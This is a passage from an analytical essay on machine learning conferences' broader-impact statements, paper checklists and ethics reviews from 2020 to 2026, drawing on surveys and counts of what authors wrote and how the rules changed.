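The group thought a conference should publish even a paper that would clearly do more harm than good, but that someone who kept choosing such projects should find it hard to get a job or tenure, as plagiarists already do. NeurIPS could adopt the proposal's call for disclosure in papers but not its career penalties, because a conference doesn't decide who gets tenure.

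Hecht and colleagues anticipated two objections that came up again in 2020. The first was that nobody can predict everything people will do with a technology. They replied that researchers already make predictions whenever they claim their work will benefit society, and asked them to consider negative impacts as well. This is a fair reply to authors who promise benefits, but less persuasive for a theorist who promises nothing. The second objection was that some authors would copy out boilerplate. The group expected this, but thought even boilerplate would be an improvement, since papers almost never mentioned negative impacts.

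### What NeurIPS asked for

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include a statement on the ethical aspects and future societal consequences of their work, both positive and negative. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit, so authors did not have to cut results to make room for it.

The chairs made it easy to opt out of discussing broader impact. In an FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) said that people whose work was very theoretical, or too general to have any particular application, could write that the discussion was not applicable. It supplied the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence" for them to use. Other authors got three unfinished sentences to complete, about benefits, negative consequences and what might happen if the system failed. Reviewers would check whether the statement was adequate, but NeurIPS promised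 not to reject any paper solely because of it. A separate provision allowed rejection on ethical grounds, and the chairs used it to reject four papers.

NeurIPS gave authors little other guidance. It linked to the 2018 proposal, a blog post by Hecht, one example of a good statement, and Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues' *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, an unofficial guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It was also unclear when authors should add the statement. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) that statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, to protect authors' anonymity during review. But NeurIPS's answers told authors to include the section in the version for reviewers.

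Jessica Hullman, a Northwestern computer scientist who followed the experiment from outside, compared reading the official messages to "doing a puzzle". In *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, a December 2020 blog post, she identified several possible purposes, such as giving researchers practice in thinking about ethics and making papers more balanced. She suspected the statements were also meant to help other people judge which technologies to pursue. If others will use a statement to judge the work, an author with something awkward to disclose has to decide how much to tell them, which private reflection doesn't require.

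### The argument over the rule

The announcement started an argument on Twitter almost at once. According to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020), Maria Skoularidou, a doctoral student at Cambridge, wrote that the statements might help authors see whether their work was worth submitting. Roger Grosse, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, asked for an example of a paper that researchers should withhold for such reasons.

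Joseph Redmon answered by citing his own career. He was a graduate student at the University of Washington and had created YOLO, a popular program that finds and labels objects in images. He had given up computer vision research because, as he wrote in a tweet quoted in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*, "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore".

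Grosse thought that predicting AI's effects on society was hard and that authors should leave it to people with the expertise. He complained that the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues", and suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors publish statements about their own impact. Redmon replied that leaving the question to others because it is hard was "a really bad argument". Deborah Raji, a fellow at New York University's AI Now Institute, told VentureBeat that such attitudes were "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". She argued that authors should think about how people will use their work because companies turn papers into products so quickly. She added that she had learned no vocabulary for these questions in her own education, which she thought was why people were "freaking out a little bit".

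Both sides accepted that most researchers lacked the training to write impact statements, but they disagreed about whether that was a reason to excuse researchers or to make them start. Authors know things that outsiders don't, such as where a method tends to fail. But Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) warned in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* that projecting harms is far from trivial. Hullman later pointed out that the rule's advocates thought consequences were hard to see without careful reflection, yet expected people who had never considered them to describe them well. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), she proposed that authors cite existing critical research when they discuss related work, since they already know how to write about related work. A commenter replied that authors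 would copy the same few citations from paper to paper.

Others predicted from the start that the statements would be filler. *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (Ofer, 2020) reproduced part of the call on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there invoked Goodhart's law, the idea that people game a measure once it becomes a target. Another expected some "extra fluff sections" at worst, but hoped that over time the practice would normalize concern about safety in the field. A third called the rule "wokeness gone wild".

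Redmon gave up more than anyone else in this episode, but on Bicchieri's account his decision is evidence of a moral conviction rather than a norm, because it did not depend on what other people did. He stopped before NeurIPS announced its rule, while the rest of his field carried on. He had aired his concerns in a talk as early as 2018, according to *Code No Evil*, a report on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some of his colleagues thought he had chosen badly. Kevin Zakka, a master's student at Stanford, wrote that Redmon could have used his standing to raise awareness instead, and others suggested that he move to medical imaging.

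Littman told VentureBeat that norms around the statements were "not yet well established" and that he expected them to form over the next several conferences.

### What authors wrote

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, is from the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. It covers misuse, fairness and energy use. The paper credits the people who did the analysis, and it won one of the conference's best paper awards.

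OpenAI's GPT-3 statement went far beyond what the rule demanded, but it is weak evidence that the rule succeeded. OpenAI had already published reports on the misuse of GPT-2 when no conference required them, and it would probably have written much of this statement anyway. Most authors wrote about a paragraph. The median statement had 138 words and the mean was 169, not far from the 191 words of NeurIPS's example.

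Ashurst and colleagues estimated how many authors had declined to write a real statement. They counted anything over 60 words as an attempt and read the 361 shorter statements themselves. They classified 185 papers, or 10%, as opting out. That total includes 45 of the 74 statements they found ambiguous, so the share could be as low as 7% or as high as 11%, depending on how one reads those 74. The 60-word threshold is a bigger weakness, because it counts longer statements as attempts even if they are evasive.

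| Subject area | Papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

The differences between subjects are what one would expect if authors answered honestly, since a theorem about convergence has fewer visible consequences than a medical application. Computer vision, Redmon's old field, fits this pattern less well. Its statements averaged 166 words, slightly below the average for all papers, while those in natural language processing averaged 223 even excluding the GPT-3 paper. Length is a poor measure of thought, but a below-average figure is odd for a subject with such obvious uses in surveillance. Statements averaged 182 words when all of a paper's authors worked in the United States and 135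 when all worked in China. That gap may have as much to do with writing in English as with attitudes.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 statements and sorted their contents into themes. Bias came up in 24% of the statements, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. The environment and interpretability each came up in 10%, and labour in only 6%, although the effect of automation on jobs was one of Hecht and colleagues' leading examples of harm. The most common themes were ones that machine learning researchers already studied as technical problems. An author who mentions bias can point to methods for reducing it, but machine learning has no comparable methods for reducing unemployment.

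A theme's share measures only how many authors raised an issue, and some raised it very briefly. In 2024, Hullman called many of the statements "fairly vacuous" because they named privacy or fairness without engaging with research on either. Nanayakkara and colleagues also found that some authors left out negative impacts or said there were none, and that some wrote only about effects on their own technical field.

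Ashurst and colleagues checked the balance between good and bad across all the papers by counting words. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". They call this a crude proxy. For example, it misses an author who mentions a use in healthcare as a benefit. The unfinished sentences that NeurIPS supplied also contained the words "positive" and "negative", so authors who merely filled in the gaps would add to both counts. But the count agrees with what Nanayakkara and colleagues found by reading statements, which makes the tilt towards the positive fairly believable.

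### What authors thought of the exercise

The statements contain little evidence of what their authors thought of the rule. For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), who worked at the Montreal company Element AI, circulated an anonymous questionnaire about it through email lists, Slack channels and social media. They received 50 responses, 37 from people who had submitted to NeurIPS.

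The vast majority of submitters spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it," one respondent admitted. Another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." But some supporters found the thinking itself the most valuable part.

Of 50 respondents, 28 (56%) disagreed that "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, and 22 (44%) agreed. This was not a vote against ethics in papers, as some respondents found the wording too broad or felt unqualified to answer, and Abuhamad and Rheault sensed a general feeling that assessing impact was important. Even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random. People chose whether to answer, and those with strong views may have been more likely to.

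The survey is more informative about normative expectations. More than 75% of submitters believed that reviewers had not taken the statements into account, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. Most of these submitters apparently expected no reviewer to mind a careless statement. With only 37 respondents, the percentages are imprecise, but the sample would have to be very skewed for three quarters to expect no scrutiny if most authors in the field did expect it.

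The chairs' report on the reviewing, which Hullman quotes, suggests that these authors were largely right. About 9% of submissions had no broader-impact section, which would be roughly 850 of the 9,467 that NeurIPS received. The chairs knew about these omissions but rejected no paper for them during review, the only stage at which most authors have something to lose. They required the section only in the final versions of accepted papers.

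### Why 90% participation is weak evidence

Ashurst and colleagues count 90% of accepted papers as taking part, but this is weak evidence of a strong norm. NeurIPS would not publish a paper without the section, so once a paper was accepted, its authors could choose only between writing a paragraph and writing a line. The paragraph took just an hour or two, so writing one doesn't show whether authors believed in the rule or thought it silly.

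Suppose that 95% of authors would write a paragraph if they were following a binding norm, and 85% if they only wanted to avoid trouble (both figures are invented). An author's paragraph would then be about 1.1 times (95/85) as likely under the first explanation as under the second, so it would barely help us choose between them. An overall rate of 90% would be exactly halfway between the two predicted rates.

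Theory papers are the best evidence on the other side. NeurIPS had explicitly told theorists that they could skip the statement, yet 75% of theory papers contained more than an opt-out. Some theorists may have thought the question of broader impact deserved an answer. Others may have written a paragraph as a precaution, since reviewers were supposed to check whether the section was adequate and might dispute an opt-out. Either motive would have produced the same paragraphs while the requirement was in force.

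It would be more telling if authors had disclosed things that could hurt them. Hullman pointed out that a frank statement might alert a reviewer to a danger they would otherwise have missed. The reviewer could then flag the paper, which might fail on ethical grounds. NeurIPS would have kept its promise not to reject papers solely because of the statement, but the author would have "handed over the matches that started the fire". An author could avoid this risk by writing a vague statement.

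The rule therefore made it safer to be vague, which could explain much of the statements' emphasis on benefits even if authors were neither dishonest nor indifferent. Authors who plainly described a serious danger took a risk to comply with the rule. The number of such authors would be better evidence of a norm than the number of paragraphs written.

By 2024 ICML also required impact statements, but it made the minimum even easier to meet by giving authors with little to add two finished sentences to paste in, according to Hullman. Hecht and colleagues had discouraged boilerplate, though they expected authors to write it anyway, and had not proposed that conferences supply it.

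### Predicted and observed effects

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) listed the rule's expected benefits and risks before anyone had analysed the full set of statements. It drew on older schemes such as the review boards that approve research on human subjects. In one British trial, nanoscience researchers applying for grants had to list the risks of their projects. Most listed minor ones such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, these applicants said they felt "out of their depth".

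Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues later used the list to assess the NeurIPS statements. Ashurst worked on both papers and on the unofficial guide for authors, so she had some interest in seeing the rule succeed, which makes the unflattering findings more credible.

| Prediction | Evidence from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Benefit: researchers anticipate harms that others would miss | None clear; the commonest themes were already familiar |
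| Benefit: researchers, companies or governments act on the warnings | None |
| Benefit: authors reflect, and readers become more aware | Some; a few statements were thorough, and some survey respondents valued the exercise |
| Benefit: the field learns where it agrees and works with outsiders | Some; common concerns became visible, and 16% of surveyed submitters sought outside help |
| Risk: statements are poor or biased | Considerable; many were short, and they tilted towards benefits |
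| Risk: the exercise trivialises ethics | Some; many authors wrote a line or two |
| Risk: researchers come to resent the task | Some; survey respondents mocked it or called it a burden |
| Risk: readers feel falsely reassured | Not tested |
| Risk: authors conclude that ethics is an afterthought, or a job for individuals | Not tested |
| Risk: the field becomes polarised | Little; people quarrelled in public, and the survey split on the framing |

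The data supported the predicted risks better than the predicted benefits, but the risks were also easier to observe, because anyone can find a bad statement in the proceedings. If writing a statement led some authors not to submit, as Skoularidou said it might, the proceedings would contain no statement from those papers. The studies of published statements also leave out every paper that NeurIPS rejected.

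The statements were unlikely to lead to much action in any case. As Prunkl and colleagues noted, NeurIPS authors wrote them after finishing their work, whereas a review board examines a project before it begins. An author who discovered a serious problem in the last week before the deadline could mention it or give up the paper, but could hardly choose a different project. At best, writing the statement would influence the author's next project, and nobody tracked whether it did.

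NeurIPS also gave everyone the same instructions, so there was no comparison group, and the effect of the rule can't be separated from the effect of the growing concern about AI that had led to it. A commenter on Hullman's 2024 post suggested excusing a random half of papers from the requirement and checking a year later whether their effects on society looked any worse. A smaller experiment, with two versions of the instructions, could have tested whether clearer guidance produced franker statements.

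Ashurst and colleagues warn against judging such a requirement by its first year, when authors had little guidance and hardly any examples. In the survey, 92% of respondents said examples would have helped them most. By the end of 2020, authors had nearly 1,900 examples to consult, good and bad, but NeurIPS dropped the separate section before the next round of papers.

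## Softening the rule: from required statement to checklist

The separate section on broader impact lasted one year. In 2021 four new programme chairs replaced it with the NeurIPS Paper Checklist, a list of questions about responsible research that authors answer at the end of their submission. Authors still had to answer a question about harm, but could now say they had not discussed it. The change is a rough natural experiment, because if the norm is binding, authors should keep following it after the formal rule is loosened somewhat.

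### What the 2021 chairs changed, and why

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to write about both the good and bad consequences of their work. In 2021, it instead required them to answer yes, no or not applicable to the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could add a short justification. The four chairs, Beygelzimer and colleagues, explained that "yes" was generally preferable, but that "no" was fine in some cases and was not a ground for rejection. Authors who had not discussed harm could therefore comply fully by truthfully answering "no".

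Authors could discuss harm anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted towards the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give societal impacts priority in the extra space, though authors could use it for results instead. Writing about misuse now left slightly less room for the rest of the paper than it had under the earlier rule.

The chairs also promised to tell reviewers to reward authors, rather than punish them, for being open about limitations and possible harm. This addressed Hullman's worry that a frank statement could get a paper rejected. The promise could only encourage openness if authors believed it, and most of the submitters surveyed in 2020 thought reviewers ignored the statements.

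To explain the change, the chairs cited a survey of 2020 authors, a workshop on broader impacts, the practices of other communities, and conversations with researchers inside and outside the field. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and "more flexibility in how they discuss this in their papers".

The rule probably became more flexible because authors complained. The chairs wrote that they wanted to place "minimal burden" on authors, and the new format relieved theorists of a section that many had found pointless. But authors had also asked for guidance, which was hardly a demand for abolition. In Abuhamad and Rheault's small survey, nearly everyone wanted examples. Some of the redesign had little to do with complaints. NeurIPS had used a reproducibility checklist since 2019, and the chairs wanted to combine it with the impact statement and cover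 more ground. They put the questions into the paper template, hoping that authors would notice them early. This partly answered critics of the 2020 rule, who had objected that authors thought about harm only when the work was finished. The chairs published no figures from the author survey with their explanation, so how much complaints influenced them is a matter of judgement.

In its ethics guidelines that August, NeurIPS (2021) did not present the change as a retreat, writing that the chairs had "consolidated the effort started in 2020". Organisers would probably describe the change this way whether it was a retreat or an improvement, so what authors did next is better evidence of which it was.

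### From 90% to 33%

Ashurst and colleagues found that 1,713 of the 1,898 papers accepted in 2020, or 90%, contained more than an opt-out. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found text on societal impact in 768 papers from 2021, or 32.9%. Taken at face value, the drop means that about 57 in every 100 papers had carried a statement only because NeurIPS required one.

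The two teams counted differently, however. In 2020 each published paper had a section on societal impact. In 2021 the discussion could be anywhere, so Liu and colleagues wrote a program that searched the papers and their PDF supplements for five phrases, including "broader impact" and "negative impact", and extracted the text from the phrase to the next section heading. The program would miss a paper that warned of forgery without using any of the five phrases. To check for such cases, the team read a random dozen of the 1,566 papers in which the program had found none of the phrases, and found no discussion of societal impact.

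This is reassuring, but a dozen is a small sample. Even if 22% of the passed-over papers had contained a discussion, a random dozen would miss them all about one time in twenty. Adding 22% of the 1,566 to the 768 would give roughly 1,110 papers, or 48% of the total.

Other errors would make the true figure lower. The phrase "negative impact" can refer to a model's accuracy, and the checklist question contains the words "societal impact", so a paper that reprinted the checklist might match without discussing societal impact. The 768 also include authors who wrote only that theoretical work has no societal impact. Liu and colleagues found that claim in 7.8% of the statements they read closely, and Ashurst and colleagues would have classed the shorter ones as opting out. Excluding all of them would bring the 2021 share down to about 30%. A comparable figure for 2021 is therefore probably between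 30% and 48%, still far below 90%.

Differences in counting cannot explain a fall of that size, but several things changed at once, and accepting "no" as an answer was only one of them. The question now covered only negative impacts, so authors who saw only benefits had less reason to write. Authors also had less space. Some could consider misuse, decide they had little to report, and explain this in a line of the checklist. NeurIPS did not require accepted papers to include the checklist, so some of those explanations were never published. How much was lost depends on whether the 2020 rule was meant to inform readers or to make authors reflect in private. Readers clearly got less information, but the fall in published statements is weak evidence that authors stopped reflecting.

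The third of authors who still wrote something were under some pressure to do so, because reviewers would see their answer and the chairs had told authors that "yes" was preferable. But an average can hide a norm that holds in one part of the field. If nearly everyone who worked on generating faces discussed misuse and almost no one in optimisation did, the total could still come to a third.

Some authors may have felt an obligation to discuss harm before the rule was softened. Littman, the communications chair in 2020, had expected norms to form over several conferences, but this one had had only one conference to do so. By accepting "no", the chairs may have told authors that a discussion mattered less than they had begun to think. Still, the figures show that most authors had not come to feel that they owed their colleagues a discussion of harm regardless of the rule.

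### What authors still wrote

Liu and colleagues drew a random 30% of the 768 statements, 231 in all, and sorted them by theme. NeurIPS had asked only about negative impacts, but 84 of the 231 (36%) discussed positive ones, and a few of those discussed only positive ones. Covering both is a reasonable way to discuss a technology, and authors may also have kept to the 2020 format, which had asked for both.

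The statements were a little shorter than before, with a median of 113 words for those in the main body of a paper, compared with the 2020 median of 136 reported by Liu and colleagues. Researchers often attributed the danger to something other than their own work. In 33 statements (14%) they blamed malicious users, such as people making deepfakes, and in 41 (18%) they blamed people who might apply the method where it did not belong. Others left the problem to future research or to practitioners, who they said should take "care". Some argued that their paper only shared the risks of its subfield. One paper on clustering acknowledged that clustering methods can raise fairness and privacy problems, but said it expected to introduce no new ones.

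That argument is often correct. A slightly faster clustering method probably adds very little to the harm that clustering can do. But machine learning advances through many small papers, as critics of OpenAI pointed out in 2019, so if every author reasons this way, no one is responsible for the total harm.

Only 26 statements (11%) proposed a way of reducing the harm they described, and five (2.2%) reported that the authors had carried one out. The true share reporting this among all 768 statements could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. These five matter more than the rest because mitigating a harm takes more work than writing a paragraph about it. Even so, the authors may not have sacrificed anything to do it. In one case, they named the environmental impact of training large models as a harm and offered their own efficient algorithm as the remedy, but the algorithm would have been worth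 publishing regardless of concerns about the climate.

The statements might not show when authors responded to a risk by leaving out code or dropping a project. The low figure is therefore better evidence about what authors wrote than about everything they did.

### The NeurIPS checklist in 2026

NeurIPS has kept the checklist but reversed one of the 2021 changes. By 2024 the question again covered positive as well as negative impacts, as the copy in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) shows. NeurIPS did not bring back the separate section. In 2025 it told authors that they could discuss negative impacts anywhere in the paper, as long as the discussion fit within the page limit.

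The procedure has become stricter. According to the 2026 instructions, reprinted in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before review. Authors must now justify each answer in a sentence or two, even when it is "N/A", and NeurIPS publishes the final answers with the paper. Justification and publication were both optional in 2021. Reviewers are to treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but answering "no" or "N/A" is still generally not grounds for rejection.

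Under the accompanying guidance, authors should point out a direct path to a harmful use, such as a better image generator that could produce deepfakes. They need not mention that a general method for training neural networks might help someone train a deepfake generator faster. The next question concerns safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse, with pre-trained language models as the first example. NeurIPS suggests usage guidelines, restricted access or safety filters. This is close to the problem that OpenAI raised with GPT-2, and every author who submits to the conference now has to answer a question about it, though for most papers the answer is a quick "N/A".

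Three preprints from 2026 illustrate how authors answer the question on broader impacts, though they cannot show how common each kind of answer is. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, propose a statistical test for data that arrive bit by bit. They answered "no", explaining that they had mentioned a benefit in their introduction and adding, "We did not address any negative societal impacts." Greenstein and Hallak (2026) answered "N/A" for *Achieving Directional-Stationarity from a Single Random Direction Step*, a paper on optimisation theory, and offered to add a discussion in a revised version "if required by venue policy". *ReviewGuard* (2026), a paper on using AI in peer review, answered "yes". It warned that people might game its system by farming citations or rely too heavily on its scores, although its previous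 answer had reported finding no negative impacts.

Xu and colleagues were frank about what their paper leaves out, whereas omissions were harder to spot in the vague paragraphs of 2020. But NeurIPS asks authors who answer "no" to explain why, and Xu and colleagues only restated the omission. Greenstein and Hallak's offer to write the discussion if NeurIPS insisted is a small but clear example of compliance that depends on a formal requirement. Nothing in their answer suggests that they thought colleagues expected the discussion.

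### How other conferences adapted the rule

ICML first borrowed the lighter version of the rule. Its 2023 guidelines, based on the 2022 NeurIPS checklist, included the question about negative societal impacts. By 2024 ICML required a statement, and it still does. In its 2026 call for papers, ICML requires a separate section outside the page limit. The wording is almost identical to that of the 2020 NeurIPS rule, which Ofer reproduced on LessWrong and which NeurIPS has since dropped.

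ICML offers authors ready-made text for papers whose consequences are the familiar ones of advancing machine learning. The text refers to many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to consider whether they have more to say, and warns that the statement will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a preprint on AI agents that make their own software tools, still has the template's instructions to authors under the heading "Impact Statement", with the ready-made text in quotation marks.

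ICML has also relaxed its ethics policy. The 2024 version of its *Publication Ethics* required authors to explain their reasoning and possible mitigations whenever their methods, applications or data carried risks. In 2025 ICML limited this to risks "directly associated" with the work, and strongly encouraged mitigation instead of expecting it. It added that authors need not comprehensively address risks from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". For research on weapons, authors were previously expected to recommend ways to reduce the risk, but now they "may" do so where appropriate. The current policy, ICML's *Research Ethics*, keeps the 2025 wording.

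The exemption is partly sensible, since nobody can list everything that people might do with a new optimiser, and authors who try will produce filler. But GPT-2 was a general-purpose method too, and in February 2019 its misuse was largely speculative. A team with a similar model today could cite ICML's wording to justify saying very little, though the word "comprehensively" implies that the team should say something.

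Conferences on language research adopted the checklist rather than the statement. In 2022 the chairs of NAACL, the North American conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, made a checklist compulsory. They based it largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version, according to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*. They wanted reviewers to flag ethical problems earlier and more consistently, and thought ethics "should not come as an afterthought". The checklist is now part of ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared reviewing system, where authors are also expected to discuss societal impact in the paper itself.

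Since 2025 the association has published the checklist answers for accepted papers, beginning with EMNLP, one of its largest conferences. ACL Rolling Review also reminded authors, in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, that incorrect or misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. Authors therefore have more reason to answer carefully than NeurIPS authors had in 2021.

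Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the published answers for 3,214 EMNLP papers and reported that 53% of authors dismissed the question of whether they had discussed potential risks. Among authors who answered "no" to any question that called for an explanation, 44.9% explained in ten words or fewer, or not at all. About one in six of those who answered "no" on risks left the explanation blank. In the main track, 15.5% of the checklists contained contradictions, such as authors saying they had used no datasets or code and then claiming to have documented them.

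Carelessness on that scale is hard to reconcile with a strong norm, but the 53% figure needs careful interpretation. Only 223 main-track papers, about 12%, appear to have answered "no" on risks, so most of the others presumably marked the question as not applicable. That answer may be right for a paper on parsing grammar. Jinnath and Zhao also admit that counting words is a crude test, since a short explanation can be adequate. But the "yes" answers may overstate how many papers discussed risks, because some authors who answered "yes" pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations.

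### Optional and compulsory statements in AI music research

Research on AI and music allows a comparison, because one of its conferences makes ethics statements optional and another requires them. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) reviewed both. ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval, gives authors an optional extra page for ethics. In 2024, 37 of its 133 papers (28%) used the page, and 29 (22%) used it to discuss ethical implications. Most of the other eight only reported that a review board had approved the study.

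NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires an ethics statement. Of 50 papers on AI from 2024 and 2025, 49 had one. Most followed the wording of the instructions, covering matters such as funding and consent, and few went beyond them.

| Conference | What authors had to do | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Write a section, outside the page limit | 90% wrote more than an opt-out |
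| NeurIPS 2021 | Answer a question; any discussion inside the page limit | 33% had text on societal impact |
| ISMIR 2024 | Nothing; extra page available | 28% used the page |
| NIME 2024–25, AI papers | Write a statement | 98% wrote one |
| EMNLP 2025 | Answer a question; answers published | About 47% said they had discussed risks |

These conferences differ in subject, size and instructions, and the percentages measure different things. Still, fewer than a third of ISMIR authors wrote about ethics, even though they lost no space by doing so. A figure as low as the one for NeurIPS in 2021 can therefore occur without a tighter page limit, which the NeurIPS figures alone could not show.

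Barnett and colleagues criticise NeurIPS for replacing its statement with a "long and tedious checklist that does not reach the readers", and argue that such lists lead researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy. NeurIPS now publishes the answers, which weakens the complaint about readers. Barnett and colleagues want audio conferences to require an ethics page, but their own findings from NIME suggest that a requirement mostly produces paragraphs that repeat the instructions. They anticipate this, and propose that conferences show authors good examples and collect the statements a week before the papers.

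The music papers also suggest that authors can see harms beyond the familiar technical ones. Of the 29 ISMIR papers that discussed ethics, eight (28%) mentioned that the technology might displace workers, compared with 6% of the NeurIPS statements sampled from 2020. People building a music generator have an obvious reason to worry about musicians, and many researchers in the field know some. These authors also chose to discuss ethics, so they were probably more concerned than average.

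### Dilution, or a rule that lasted

This history can be read as a weakening of the rule under pressure. NeurIPS stopped requiring a discussion after one year, citing what authors wanted, and the number of discussions fell by more than half. ICML later brought the requirement back, but gave authors ready-made text that satisfies it and then narrowed the risks they have to consider. Authors can comply with either conference's rule without thinking about harm.

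The other reading is that a lighter rule lasted and spread. Later NeurIPS chairs could have dropped the question, but instead they made justifications compulsory and published them. ICML and the language conferences voluntarily adopted versions of the rule, and ICML began to require a statement after NeurIPS had stopped requiring one.

A conference's decision to copy the rule is strong evidence of a binding norm only if the conference had a good reason not to copy it, and here the reasons were slight. A conference loses almost nothing by adding a question that authors can answer with "N/A", and the same checklist helps with reproducibility, which organisers wanted anyway. The rule's spread is fairly good evidence that organisers now expect a major conference to ask about societal impact. It is much weaker evidence that authors share this expectation, since most left out the discussion when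 they had the choice.

The two readings are compatible, since people have little reason to fight an undemanding rule. If every theorist had been forced to write a page, the resistance might have been enough for NeurIPS to abolish the rule. ICML could provide a better test than any of the figures so far, because each author there can either paste in the ready-made text or write something else. If many whose work carries an obvious risk chose to describe it, they would be weighing harm more than the rule requires.

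## Sanctions: ethics review and public condemnation

An author who wrote a careless impact statement in 2020 risked little. But NeurIPS introduced ethics review for flagged papers that year, which could lead to rejection. Outside the conferences, researchers have also punished colleagues, most visibly through open letters.

### Who flags, who reviews and who decides

In 2020, ethics review at NeurIPS began with a question on the review form. The conference's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) asked reviewers whether a submission raised ethical concerns, for example because its data reinforced unfair bias or its main purpose was to cause injury. Reviewers were to keep the answer separate from their score. If the area chair shared the concern, specialists in ethics and machine learning would look at the paper. The programme chairs said they had appointed an ethics adviser and a pool of 22 such specialists,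 in an account quoted in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. The programme chairs made the final decision with the area chairs and the original reviewers.

In 2021, the chairs made a flag from a single reviewer enough to trigger an ethics review, and NeurIPS assigned two ethics reviewers to each flagged paper, even if it had no chance of acceptance (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021, *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*). The aim was to educate authors rather than police them. Authors could respond to the ethics reviewers during the discussion period, and the chairs handled the few serious cases themselves.

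Ethics reviewers seem to have less formal power now than at the start. Littman, the communications chair in 2020, told VentureBeat that NeurIPS would accept a flagged paper only if the ethics reviewers also assessed it positively, effectively a veto. The NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers describes them as advisers who report risks and recommend remedies, and says that the programme committee alone decides.

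### The four rejections of 2020

Thirteen papers went to the ethics reviewers in 2020. NeurIPS rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset or discussing the risks more clearly. As Prunkl and colleagues report, only flagged papers with strong technical reviews reached the ethics reviewers, and most submissions fail on technical grounds. The four rejections are therefore better compared with the 1,898 papers NeurIPS accepted that year than with all 9,467 submissions. If the four would otherwise have been accepted, NeurIPS rejected on ethical grounds about one in 475 of the papers that were good enough to get in, compared with about one in 2,400 of all submissions.

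In its 2020 call for papers, NeurIPS warned that it might reject a submission for ethical reasons "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", and the chairs then rejected four on those grounds. Liu and colleagues are therefore mistaken in writing that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. Their mistake probably comes from the advice to authors, in which NeurIPS ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its broader-impact statement. Rejection depended on whether the work was harmful, however good or bad the statement was. The statement did matter once somebody had flagged the paper, since some conditional acceptances required authors to revise the statement thoroughly.

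The rejections provoked an argument about who should judge the ethics of research. Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, called them alarming in a tweet and asked how NeurIPS would guard against ideological bias (reproduced in New Vision Tech News, *scientific conferences in the business of policing the perceived ethics*, 2020). Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, replied that people like Domingos lacked the humility to admit they had no skills in qualitative work.

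Her reply didn't answer his reasonable question. The post on Computational Complexity made a similar point more calmly, noting that outsiders could not tell what criteria the chairs had used and that enforcing professional ethics can be hard to distinguish from rejecting papers whose results one dislikes. In 2021, NeurIPS acknowledged that it had previously lacked public guidelines on what counted as an ethical problem, and published some. Thousands of other researchers will learn little about what to avoid when a conference punishes four sets of authors under unpublished criteria.

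### What ethics reviewers asked for in 2021

In 2021 reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 NeurIPS submissions (2.9%) for ethics review. The conference conditionally accepted eight papers and eventually accepted all of them. It rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds because the authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final deadline. It rejected another from its new datasets and benchmarks track, partly for ethical reasons.

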